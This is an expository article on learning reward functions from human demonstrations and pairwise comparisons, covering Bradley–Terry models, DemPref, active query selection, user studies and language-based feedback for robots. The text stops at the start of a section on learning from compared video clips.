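# Learning robot skills and dialogue control from human preferences

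## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations and from comparisons

Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning methods teach a machine what counts as good behaviour. A person picks the better of two things the machine did, such as two arm movements or two conversations. A program works out a scoring rule from many such judgements, and the machine then trains to score well. Classical inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, works out the scoring rule from demonstrations. A person performs the task, and the program looks for a rule under which that performance would be a good choice. Engineers use both approaches for robots and dialogue systems, where people often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it.

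### States, actions, policies and rewards

Both approaches build on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains the basic terms using the example of a robot that reaches for an object on a desk. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which in this example consists of the positions and velocities of the robot and the object. An action is one control command. After each action the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The state must contain enough information that knowing what happened earlier would not help to predict what comes next, a requirement called the Markov property.

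The policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. A reward function r gives each step a number, for instance a positive one when the gripper gets closer to the object and a negative one when it hits an obstacle. A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its score is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

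Training searches for the policy with the highest expected score.

A conversation can be described in the same terms. Sugiyama (2016), in *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*, takes the user's latest dialogue act as the state and the system's next dialogue act as the action. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as asking a question, greeting someone or expressing sympathy. If the user says they like films, the system might ask which ones, express sympathy, or state a preference of its own. Each conversation is one trajectory. The Markov property holds only loosely, because the label of the last utterance leaves out most of what the two parties have said.

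### Why a hand-written reward falls short

Suppose a robot has to place a plate carefully in a dish rack. A programmer gives it 10 points for a plate in the rack. A policy that slams the plate into the rack earns all 10, so she subtracts points for force on contact. The robot then moves very slowly, so she also subtracts points for time. Now she has to decide how many seconds a unit of force is worth, and she doesn't know. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (da Silva, Reali Costa and Lima, 2006) starts from the same difficulty, that the right reward is "not at all obvious" when a task has several objectives, such as reaching a target fast and spending little energy.

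A reward for being a good listener is harder to define. A troubleshooting dialogue can earn its reward when the fault is fixed, but Sugiyama notes that in counselling nobody can identify the state that counts as success. Rewarding every question would produce a system that asks too many. Some developers asked annotators to rate whole dialogues and used the ratings as rewards. Sugiyama objects that a rating scale shows which dialogues are better but not by how much, so adding ratings makes little sense. Two annotators who think equally well of a dialogue may also give it different ratings.

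### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal. Sensible rewards can also be hard to tell apart. If a demonstrator always sets the plate down gently, a reward that subtracts one point per unit of force may fit her behaviour as well as one that subtracts fifty. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) still introduces IRL as an ill-posed problem for this reason.

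Ng and Russell used extra rules to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, for example by picking the one that puts the widest gap between the value of the demonstrated policy and that of other policies. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this method needs a good estimate of the optimal policy, which is hard to get for states the demonstrator seldom visits. They add that the method has no gap to maximize in tasks where two actions tie for best in every state.

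Later methods put probability in place of the tie-break. They commonly begin with a linear reward:

R_w(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Φ(ξ) is a list of measurable features of the trajectory, and w is the list of weights to learn. For the plate, the features might be whether it ends up in the rack (1 or 0), the peak force and the time in seconds. With weights of 10, −1 and −0.5, a gentle trajectory with force 2 that lasts 8 seconds scores 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, and a brisk one with force 6 that lasts 4 seconds scores 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. The programmer still has to supply the features, and the reward cannot include a quality she leaves out, such as the noise of the plate against the rack. A neural network can replace the list of features, but it has many more parameters to fit.

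Next comes a model of the demonstrator, who makes mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its score:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β R_w(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R_w(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the demonstrator could have produced. The number β measures the demonstrator's reliability. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the probability of the best trajectory approaches 1.

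Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a model of this kind from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. The principle selects the most spread-out of them, the one that adds no further assumption, and this distribution has the exponential form above. Fitting it means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-probability has a simple shape:

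β × (Φ of the demonstration − average Φ under the current weights)

Training raises the weight of a feature when the demonstrations contain more of it than the model's own trajectories do, and it stops when the two match. An all-zero reward is no longer a good solution, because it makes a careful placement no more probable than a dropped plate. When actions have chance outcomes, the usual formula is only an approximation. Its denominator is a sum over every possible motion, which can't be computed for a robot arm, so practical methods estimate it.

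Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidate rewards and give each a probability. The learner starts with a prior P(w) and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) × P(w)

Fifty points per unit of force and one point per unit can then both remain possible, each with a probability that reflects how well it fits the data. The reward is still ambiguous, but the learner can now measure how ambiguous it is.

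None of this helps if the demonstrations misrepresent what the person wants. Bıyık gives several reasons why they might. Arms with many joints are hard to steer by remote control, good demonstrations can take expertise, and people have habits they would not want a machine to copy. Research on driving, for example, suggests that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. In dialogue, classical IRL treats every training conversation as equally good, as Sugiyama notes. A developer must therefore throw out the mediocre ones first, which leaves little data for a large space of states and actions.

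### Inferring a reward from comparisons

A person who cannot steer the arm well can still watch two motions and say which was better. Da Silva and colleagues designed their problem for such an evaluator, who cannot perform the task optimally or write down the reward.

The standard model of that choice takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on the difference between their scores:

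P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The expression on the right is the logistic function, σ, of the gap R(A) − R(B). A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. People should therefore contradict themselves most often on pairs with nearly equal rewards, which is roughly what one would expect.

To learn a reward, the program looks for the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable. Because probabilities of independent answers multiply, it is easier to work with logarithms, and the usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood:

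Loss(w) = −Σ log σ(R_w(preferred) − R_w(rejected))

The sum runs over all the comparisons. With natural logarithms, a reward that already puts the preferred trajectory 2 points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13 on that pair. One that has them level incurs 0.69, and one that has the preferred trajectory 2 points behind incurs 2.13. For a linear reward, each step of training moves the weights in the direction

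(1 − p) × (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected))

where p is the probability that the current reward gives to the person's actual answer. Answers that the reward already predicts with confidence barely move it.

Suppose a person prefers the gentle plate trajectory to the brisk one. The gentle trajectory's features differ from the brisk one's by 0 for the rack, −4 for force and +4 for seconds, so training penalizes force more and time less, by equal amounts. A single answer doesn't show which of the two weights was wrong. The weight on getting the plate into the rack doesn't change, because both trajectories put it there.

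Applying the Bradley–Terry model to summed rewards assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. A rival model replaces the sum with regret, which measures how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best available ones.

### One model for both kinds of data

The formulas for demonstrations and comparisons look alike because they are the same formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of human feedback as a noisy choice c from a set of options C:

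P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summed over all options c′ in C

Jeon and colleagues call this a reward-rational choice. For a comparison, C contains the two trajectories shown, and setting β to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have produced. They also derive the exponential form by assuming that the person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. The exponential form is the maximum-entropy distribution under that assumption, and a wider margin gives a smaller β.

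Much of the practical difference between demonstrations and comparisons comes from the size of the option set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot must reach a goal and should keep off a rug. In the limit where the person never errs, comparing a path across the rug with a path around it rules out half the space of linear rewards, the half in which walking on the rug is good. Both paths end at the goal, so the comparison gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug shows that the person prefers it to many alternatives, including paths that never reach the goal, so it also rules out rewards that make the goal bad.

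A large option set has a drawback, though, because nobody observes which options the person had. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may be unable to make many smooth motions. A learner that counts those motions among her options will wrongly infer that she prefers clumsy ones. In a comparison, both options are on the screen, so the learner can hardly be wrong about what they were. The denominator also has only two terms, so it does not have to be estimated.

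### How much one answer is worth

The answer to a comparison between two trajectories has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the trajectories are. A demonstration can carry far more, though much of it may have no bearing on the reward. If a robot picks one of four moves at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, so a demonstration of one could convey up to 20 bits. Bıyık makes the same point by noting that a demonstration includes an action for each state along the way, while a comparison yields one verdict for two whole trajectories.

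Most comparisons provide much less than one full bit of information. In the plate example, suppose A is the gentle trajectory, B is the brisk one, and the learner knows every weight except the one on force, which is equally likely to be −1, −0.5 or 0. A's reward minus B's is then +2, 0 or −2, respectively.

| Weight on force | Score of A minus score of B | Chance of answer "A" | Probability before | Probability after "A" |
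|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the answer and rescales the results to sum to one. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, falls from 1.58 bits to 1.27, a gain of about 0.32 bits. By symmetry, "B" would have given the same gain. The remaining 0.68 bits of the one-bit answer are noise, which even someone who knew the true weight could not predict.

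Pairs with wider gaps are more informative, up to a point. With gaps of +10, 0 and −10, the two outer hypotheses would predict the answer almost with certainty, but the middle one would still make both answers equally likely, so the expected gain would be about 0.67 bits. To get close to a full bit, the learner needs a pair that divides the remaining hypotheses into two equally probable groups that predict opposite answers, with a wide gap in each. Active queries apply this reasoning by having the learner select comparisons for their expected information.

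Repeating a comparison helps less than the usual models predict. A second "A" on the same pair would move the three probabilities to 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01 only if the two answers were independent given the reward, as those models assume. But someone who misjudged the pair once may well misjudge it the same way again.

Jeon and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot chose its type of feedback by expected information gain. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

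### What comparisons cannot detect

Some features of a reward cannot be inferred from comparisons, however many a person answers. The simplest is a constant added to the score of every trajectory. The model uses only the difference R(A) − R(B), so the constant cancels. Not knowing the constant does no harm to the policy, because the same trajectory is best whatever its value.

A constant added to every *step* also cancels if all the clips have the same length. But if the trained policy can decide when to finish, a hidden bonus per step would reward taking longer, and a hidden penalty would reward finishing sooner. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot be used to tell whether the learned reward contains a bonus or a penalty.

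*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how ambiguous the reward remains for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person. A central case is potential shaping, which assigns any number h(s) to each state s and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel in pairs. Without discounting, for example, a robot might earn 5 points for picking up the plate and lose 5 for letting go, which leaves the total for the whole task unchanged.

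Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect potential shaping if h is the same in every starting state, because the shaping then adds the same constant to every score. These comparisons also reveal nothing about the reward for transitions that the system can never reach. Comparisons of fragments of any length reveal more. For example, a clip that stops with the plate in the air would score 5 points higher under the altered reward. If people can compare all possible fragments, including single steps against an empty fragment, only the reward for impossible transitions remains undetermined.

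Errors in people's comparisons help show how far apart two rewards are. In the Bradley–Terry model, people err more often when the rewards are closer, so the gap can be inferred from the error rate. If people never erred, their choices would reveal only the order of the rewards, which stays the same when every reward is doubled. For example, the robot might have a quick way to place the plate that breaks it one time in ten, and a slow way that never does. Everyone ranks quick success above slow success and slow success above a broken plate. If these outcomes score 10, 8 and 0, the quick way is better, with an average of 9. If they score 10, 9.5 and 0, the slow way is better. Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes would be identical in both cases, but with Bradley–Terry errors, people would choose quick success over slow success 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

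The argument depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also requires a known β, because doubling β and halving the rewards gives identical answers.

In this idealised setting, demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous than noisy comparisons do, even with unlimited data. A demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann model perfectly still reveals only the *average* worth of an action, so a learner can shift reward from one chance outcome of that action to another without contradicting the data. This is harmless while the outcomes keep the probabilities they had in training. Skalse and colleagues show that if those probabilities change, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly may take arbitrary values for the affected actions. A single demonstration can still be far more informative than a single comparison. Real projects are far from this ideal, because their data sets are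 small and people match neither the demonstration model nor the comparison model exactly.

### The first papers

da Silva and colleagues had the central idea of preference-based IRL in 2006. Their algorithm keeps track of the region of weight vectors that agree with all the answers so far. It takes the corners of that region, computes the best policy for each corner by reinforcement learning, and asks an evaluator to compare those policies in pairs. Each informative answer cuts the region down, and the algorithm stops when no pair of corners yields a new cut. The method has no allowance for noise, so a single mistaken answer could remove the true weights for good.

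The test was a simulation of robots carrying victims out of a building, and the evaluator was a program with known weights for walking, crossing doors and using stairs. The algorithm needed between 3 and 28 queries. For one robot, which could open doors but not climb stairs, the true weights were −0.10, −0.15 and −0.75, and after 28 queries the learned ones averaged −0.24, −0.38 and −0.38. The learned weight on stairs was only about half the true one, but the policy was still optimal because the building's layout made that weight irrelevant to the best route. Another robot, which could neither open doors nor climb stairs, settled on a policy after 3 queries, having learned almost nothing about the weights. When its weights were transferred to robots with more abilities, they produced worse policies than the weights those robots would have learned themselves.

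In 2011 Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues used comparisons to learn a ranking of the actions available in each state, without inferring a reward. In the same year Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis recast IRL as preference elicitation, the problem in decision theory of finding out what someone prefers and by how much, although their data were demonstrations, not comparisons. They treated the demonstrator's reliability as unknown and inferred it together with the reward. Allowing for the demonstrator's errors meant the learner could avoid copying them, and in their experiments the inferred rewards led to policies that served the demonstrator's preferences better than the demonstrator had.

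## A robot arm taught with one demonstration and fifteen comparisons

A demonstration can reveal a lot about a reward, but people often give poor ones, while comparisons are easier to get right but each gives at most one bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combined the two in a method called DemPref. A person first demonstrates the task, which the program uses to make a rough estimate of the reward. The program then picks pairs of motions for the person to compare and uses the answers to refine the estimate. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) later changed how the program picks the pairs.

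The main test used a Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm on a mobile base. The arm had to bring its gripper close to a goal without hitting a box, and it had to stay low to avoid knocking over nearby objects. The researchers defined the reward as a weighted sum of three features: the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the box. The program had to learn only the three weights.

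### Two updates to one belief

The program stores what it knows as a belief, which is a probability distribution over weight vectors w. At the start, every vector of length 1 or less is equally likely. Demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_L change the belief to

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D w·(Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L))) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the starting distribution and β_D is the assumed reliability of the demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02 in most of their experiments, so that a demonstration influences the belief about w but doesn't determine it.

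The formula is the Boltzmann model without its denominator, which takes a lot of computation but also depends on w. Without the denominator, the most probable weight vector points in the direction of the demonstrations' total features, so the result depends on where each feature has its zero. If a programmer measures the distance to the goal in metres, for example, every demonstration has a positive total for that feature, and the formula assigns higher probability to rewards for staying *away* from the goal. To avoid this, she would have to rescale the feature first.

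Each answer to a comparison then updates the belief again:

b_{i+1}(w) ∝ P(answer | pair, w) × b_i(w)

The probability of the answer comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which needs no such shortcut. Someone who finds the arm hard to steer might, for example, demonstrate a path that swings far around the box. The belief then shifts towards rewards that make the box very important. Later she might compare a motion that passes fairly near the box and reaches the goal with one that stays well clear of the box but stops short of the goal. If she prefers the first, the belief shifts back towards rewards that make the box less important.

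The program cannot calculate the belief exactly, so it works with a large sample of weight vectors drawn from it.

### Choosing pairs by volume removal

Most pairs of motions would teach the program little, so it has to choose pairs carefully. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains that finding the best way to query is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Practical programs choose one pair at a time.

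The first version of DemPref took its rule for choosing from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. An answer multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that the vector gave to that answer. Before the program rescales the results, they add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the volume removed. Let p_A and p_B be the chances of the two answers, averaged over the belief. Answer A removes a volume of 1 − p_A and answer B removes 1 − p_B, so the expected removal is

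p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) = 1 − p_A² − p_B²

This is largest, at 0.5, when the program assigns both answers equal probability. Palan and colleagues maximised the smaller of the two volumes, which gives the same best pairs.

Sadigh and colleagues used the rule to construct new driving trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, in scenes with other moving vehicles. In simulation, their program found the reward faster than programs that did not choose their questions or did not construct new ones. They also proved a bound on the number of questions. Bıyık and colleagues point out that such guarantees concern the volume before rescaling, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the learned reward will be.

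A more basic flaw is that volume removal treats two kinds of uncertainty about the person's answer alike. The program may have too little information about what the person wants, or the person may have no preference between the two motions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same motion twice achieves the highest possible score under volume removal. The table compares that pair with the gentle and brisk plate placements from the previous section, and with an ideal pair.

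| Pair shown | Average chance of answer "A" | Expected volume removed | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same motion twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Gentle and brisk plate placements | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 bits |
| Half the likely rewards firmly predict "A", half firmly predict "B" | 0.50 | 0.50 | Almost 1 bit |

A program that excludes exact duplicates may still pick pairs that nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that must learn its passenger's preferred merging speed, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 divides the range in half, but the passenger can't tell which is better.

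Palan and colleagues tried a partial remedy called iterated correction. The person sees the demonstration alongside the two new motions and ranks all three, and the top-ranked motion replaces the demonstration in the next round. This way, at least one option is always reasonable. In a driving simulation that began with a poor demonstration, iterated correction reached in 10 rounds an accuracy that took far more than 25 rounds without it. With a good demonstration, reaching the same accuracy without iterated correction took about 20 rounds. Part of the gain may come from the ranking, since ranking three motions gives more information than choosing between two. The user study of DemPref did not include iterated correction.

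### Choosing pairs by information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with expected information gain, an approach that first appeared in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). The score of a pair is

I = H(answer | belief) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known exactly, so it measures how hard the question is for the person. A good pair has a high first term and a low second one. Two identical motions score 0, the lowest possible, because both terms are 1 bit. Calculating the score takes about as much computing as volume removal.

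In simulations of four tasks, with 100 randomly generated rewards for each, information gain led to faster learning in all four. The simulated teachers also gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Bıyık and colleagues then tested the questions on 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and on 12 people for the physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). For driving and tossing, they also preferred the motions produced by the rewards learned from those questions (p < 0.05). The researchers did not make this comparison on the Fetch arm because computing the best motion would have taken too long.

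### Letting people answer "about equal"

Forcing a choice between two similar motions produces answers that are close to coin flips. Bıyık and colleagues therefore added an "about equal" option, using a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 0, the "about equal" option disappears and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The experiments used δ = 1. At that setting, a person comparing two equally good motions would answer "about equal" 46% of the time and pick each motion 27% of the time. If A is better by 2 points, the person would pick A 73% of the time, answer "about equal" 22% of the time and pick B 5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person would pick B 12% of the time.

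The "about equal" option made learning faster with either way of choosing pairs. This was partly because it led to fewer wrong answers, but an "about equal" answer is also informative, because it indicates that the two rewards are close. When the researchers discarded those answers, learning slowed in three of the four tasks. With the option, two identical motions no longer have the top score under volume removal, though by the formulas above they still reach 0.64, against an upper limit of 0.67. A program that had to estimate δ along with the weights still learned faster than one that forced a choice.

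### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues give each pair a penalty c for that time, and the program picks the pair with the highest value of I − c. It stops when even the best pair has a negative value. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's time is worth, which is the same kind of problem as weighing force against seconds in the plate-rack example.

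They proved that this rule is optimal, using the fact that information from several questions overlaps. If no single question is worth its cost now, no list of questions is worth its total cost either. The proof assumes that the program fixes later questions in advance. In practice they depend on earlier answers, and an answer can occasionally make another question much more informative, so the rule is better regarded as a good approximation. In simulations where questions cost less if the pair differed mainly in one feature, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

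### Why demonstrations come first

DemPref always collects demonstrations before comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this order yields at least as much information about the reward as the reverse. Bayes' rule gives the same final belief from the same data in any order, but the program chooses its questions, and it can choose better ones after a demonstration. A program that starts with comparisons may use several questions to learn whether the arm should approach the goal at all, which a single demonstration would have shown.

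The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, with a known reliability.
- The demonstration would be the same whenever the person gave it. In reality she might give a better one after seeing the robot's attempts, and a program could use earlier answers to request a demonstration where it is most uncertain.
- Questions that the program picks one at a time after the demonstration are together at least as informative as the ones it would have picked before. This is certain for a single question. For a longer series it is plausible but not guaranteed, since a sequence of best next steps can fall short of the best sequence.

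The theorem also measures information under the program's own model of the person, so a misleading demonstration counts as informative if the model treats it as reliable. The result therefore establishes the order in which to collect demonstrations and comparisons, but not how many demonstrations to collect or whether to collect any.

In simulations on four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues gave the program one perfect demonstration either before or after 15 comparisons. Accuracy was consistently but only slightly higher when the demonstration came first, and the gap was smallest on the Fetch task. Leaving out the demonstration made a much bigger difference.

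### What a demonstration saved in simulation

Palan and colleagues tested the value of demonstrations on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft on a pad (Lunar Lander) and reaching with the Fetch arm. A simulated teacher with known weights answered the comparisons, and a planning program produced the demonstrations by searching for motions with a high true reward. They measured accuracy as the average cosine similarity between the true weights and the weights in the belief, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. All runs used volume removal.

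The second column of the table gives the number of comparisons that a program without demonstrations needed to match one demonstration plus 10 comparisons.

| Simulated task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration | Three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | Better, but only during the first 10 comparisons |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | Better |
| Fetch | 20 | Worse |

One demonstration thus replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. On Fetch, three demonstrations were still better than none, but the learner improved more slowly with three than with one. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the Fetch arm. Each further demonstration concentrates the belief more, and poor demonstrations concentrate it around the wrong weights. The learner then has to use comparisons to correct that belief. No person was involved in these runs, so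 the poor quality came from the planner's difficulties with the arm. People using a joystick or keyboard might do worse.

### The user study

Palan and colleagues recruited 15 people, six with robotics experience, to train the physical Fetch arm with two systems. Bayesian IRL used five demonstrations, while DemPref used one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. The participants steered the gripper from a keyboard after some practice, and about half used each system first. For each participant and system, the researchers trained a policy in simulation on the learned reward, then ran it three times on the real arm in a scene different from the training scene.

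Most participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and most said they would rather use DemPref for a similar task (p = 0.02 for both questions). They did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), although many had struggled with the keyboard and one described the demonstration system as difficult for someone who is not "kinetically gifted". The ease-of-use rating probably suffered because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, or more than 11 minutes for all 15. One participant also found the comparisons tricky to understand, which fits the weakness of volume removal.

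Under the policies trained by IRL, the arm often did not even try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding the box. This did little harm in the training scene, but in one of the test scenes the box was closer to the robot, and the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. If the IRL system used the same shortened formula as DemPref's first stage, the missing denominator may have contributed. The researchers suggest that better features and more varied training scenes would have helped IRL, and they leave open whether comparisons are more robust in general.

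For this task and this interface, adding comparisons to a demonstration worked better than adding more demonstrations. No group trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study cannot show that comparisons work better than demonstrations. The keyboard also put demonstrations at a disadvantage. The researchers had chosen the amounts of data so that a *simulated* person would teach both systems about equally well, but a simulated person has no trouble with a keyboard. Guiding the arm by hand might have narrowed the gap. Both systems were also given the three relevant features. With so few weights to learn, 15 comparisons can teach a robot a lot, but the study does not indicate how many it would need if it had to discover the relevant features from camera images.

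### When people demonstrate something they don't want

A better interface would not make every demonstration trustworthy. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, the driving study mentioned in the previous section, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. On a later day, the same students sat in the simulator as passengers and rated four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky braking.

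The students preferred a driving style that was significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), for example with a longer distance to the car in front. On each task, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which style was actually closest.

The Boltzmann model allows for a clumsy demonstrator's random errors, which average out over many demonstrations, but a driver who always follows too closely gives the same misleading evidence every time. DemPref can correct such a bias through comparisons, though the correction takes longer the more weight DemPref gives the demonstrations.

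The evidence is limited. The simulator had no motion, so passengers could not feel acceleration, and nearly all the participants were under 25. They chose among four styles and might have preferred another. The difference was significant on only two of the four driving tasks, which suggests that preferences depend on the situation. In a later survey of 352 people, however, which Galoustian (2021) reported in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, those who trusted AI and self-driving cars did want a car that matched their own driving. But they were answering about a hypothetical car, and Basu and colleagues had found that people describe their own driving poorly.

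### What later work changed

DemPref models the reward as a weighted sum. A person may want the arm to move at a medium speed, but a single weight on speed can only favour fast or slow. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) instead used a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can represent a reward that is highest at a medium speed. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues say that combining this model with demonstrations, as DemPref does with its own, might not be straightforward.

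In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a person one motion and let her respond in words, such as "move farther from the stove", instead of comparing two motions. Someone who rejects a motion usually knows why, but she can't explain it by choosing between A and B.

Their program first learns what such sentences mean. Each training example is a pair of trajectories with a sentence describing how they differ, whether or not anyone would consider the difference an improvement. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a language model turns each sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both models so that the sentence's list points from the first trajectory towards the second. The direction was right for 85% of new examples from one simulated task and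 83% from another.

When a person comments on a motion, the program adds the numbers representing her sentence to those representing the motion, which gives an imagined motion that follows her advice. The program then applies the Bradley–Terry model twice, with a different assumption each time. The first is that she prefers the imagined motion to the one she saw. The second is that she prefers it to the motions other comments would have produced, since she chose to mention the stove rather than speed or height. One sentence therefore yields several comparisons. In an ablation test, using both assumptions worked better than either alone.

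In simulation, the program learned faster from language than from comparisons when it picked the motions at random in both cases. Hirota and colleagues also adapted information gain to language, which sped up learning further, but they did not simulate actively chosen comparisons like DemPref's. They then had people teach a real arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan, with 10 participants in each study. Ratings were 23.9% higher on average with language than with comparisons, and teaching was 11.3% more time-efficient. These results first appeared in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024). Choosing the motions actively raised ratings by another 8.31% over choosing them at random.

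The method needs much more preparation than DemPref. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and almost 500 sentences about the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. The reward model does not take these qualities as inputs, but people still had to think of them when they built the training data. The program might not be able to use a comment about something else, such as noise.

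*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a reward. Its robot wipes a table or helps to fold a T-shirt, and the user tells it how firmly to wipe or how tightly to fold. The policy learns by behaviour cloning, which means copying the demonstrated actions directly. It also takes an extra input, a number z that represents the style. A second network computes z from each demonstration, and training pushes the difference in z between two demonstrations to be proportional to the difference between their motions. Firm and gentle wipes are therefore at opposite ends of a scale, with the others spread evenly between them.

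A person types a request such as "a bit more firmly than before". A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives the current z, the range of the scale and a label for each end, and replies with a new value. Its prompt defines a slight change as 10% to 20% of the range. The researchers collected 30 demonstrations of wiping and 15 of folding, but needed labels only for the two extreme styles. A policy that took language directly as input came close to TacStyle's accuracy when it had labels for every style in the data, but did much worse with labels for only the extremes. It also failed at repeated requests. After several rounds of "a bit more loosely", it had settled on one tightness, while TacStyle kept loosening the fold.

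A user of TacStyle can get the style they want with one sentence instead of 15 comparisons, if the demonstrations cover the range of styles. The scale has only one dimension, so the method cannot handle a request to wipe "firmly but slowly", and it does not learn how the user would trade one quality against another. Another language model wrote all the test requests, so it is unknown how well the method handles the vaguer requests that people make.

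## Simulated robots and Atari games trained on compared video clips

DemPref had only three weights to learn, because programmers had already chosen the features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used no pre-chosen features. Its reward model was a neural network that took in a simulated robot's positions and velocities, or the screen image of an Atari video game, and learned what mattered from people's answers. Such a network needs hundreds or thousands of comparisons instead of 15, so each one has to be quick. The researchers showed people clips lasting one to two seconds, and an average answer took three to five seconds. Developers later used the same approach for chat models.

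### How the loop works

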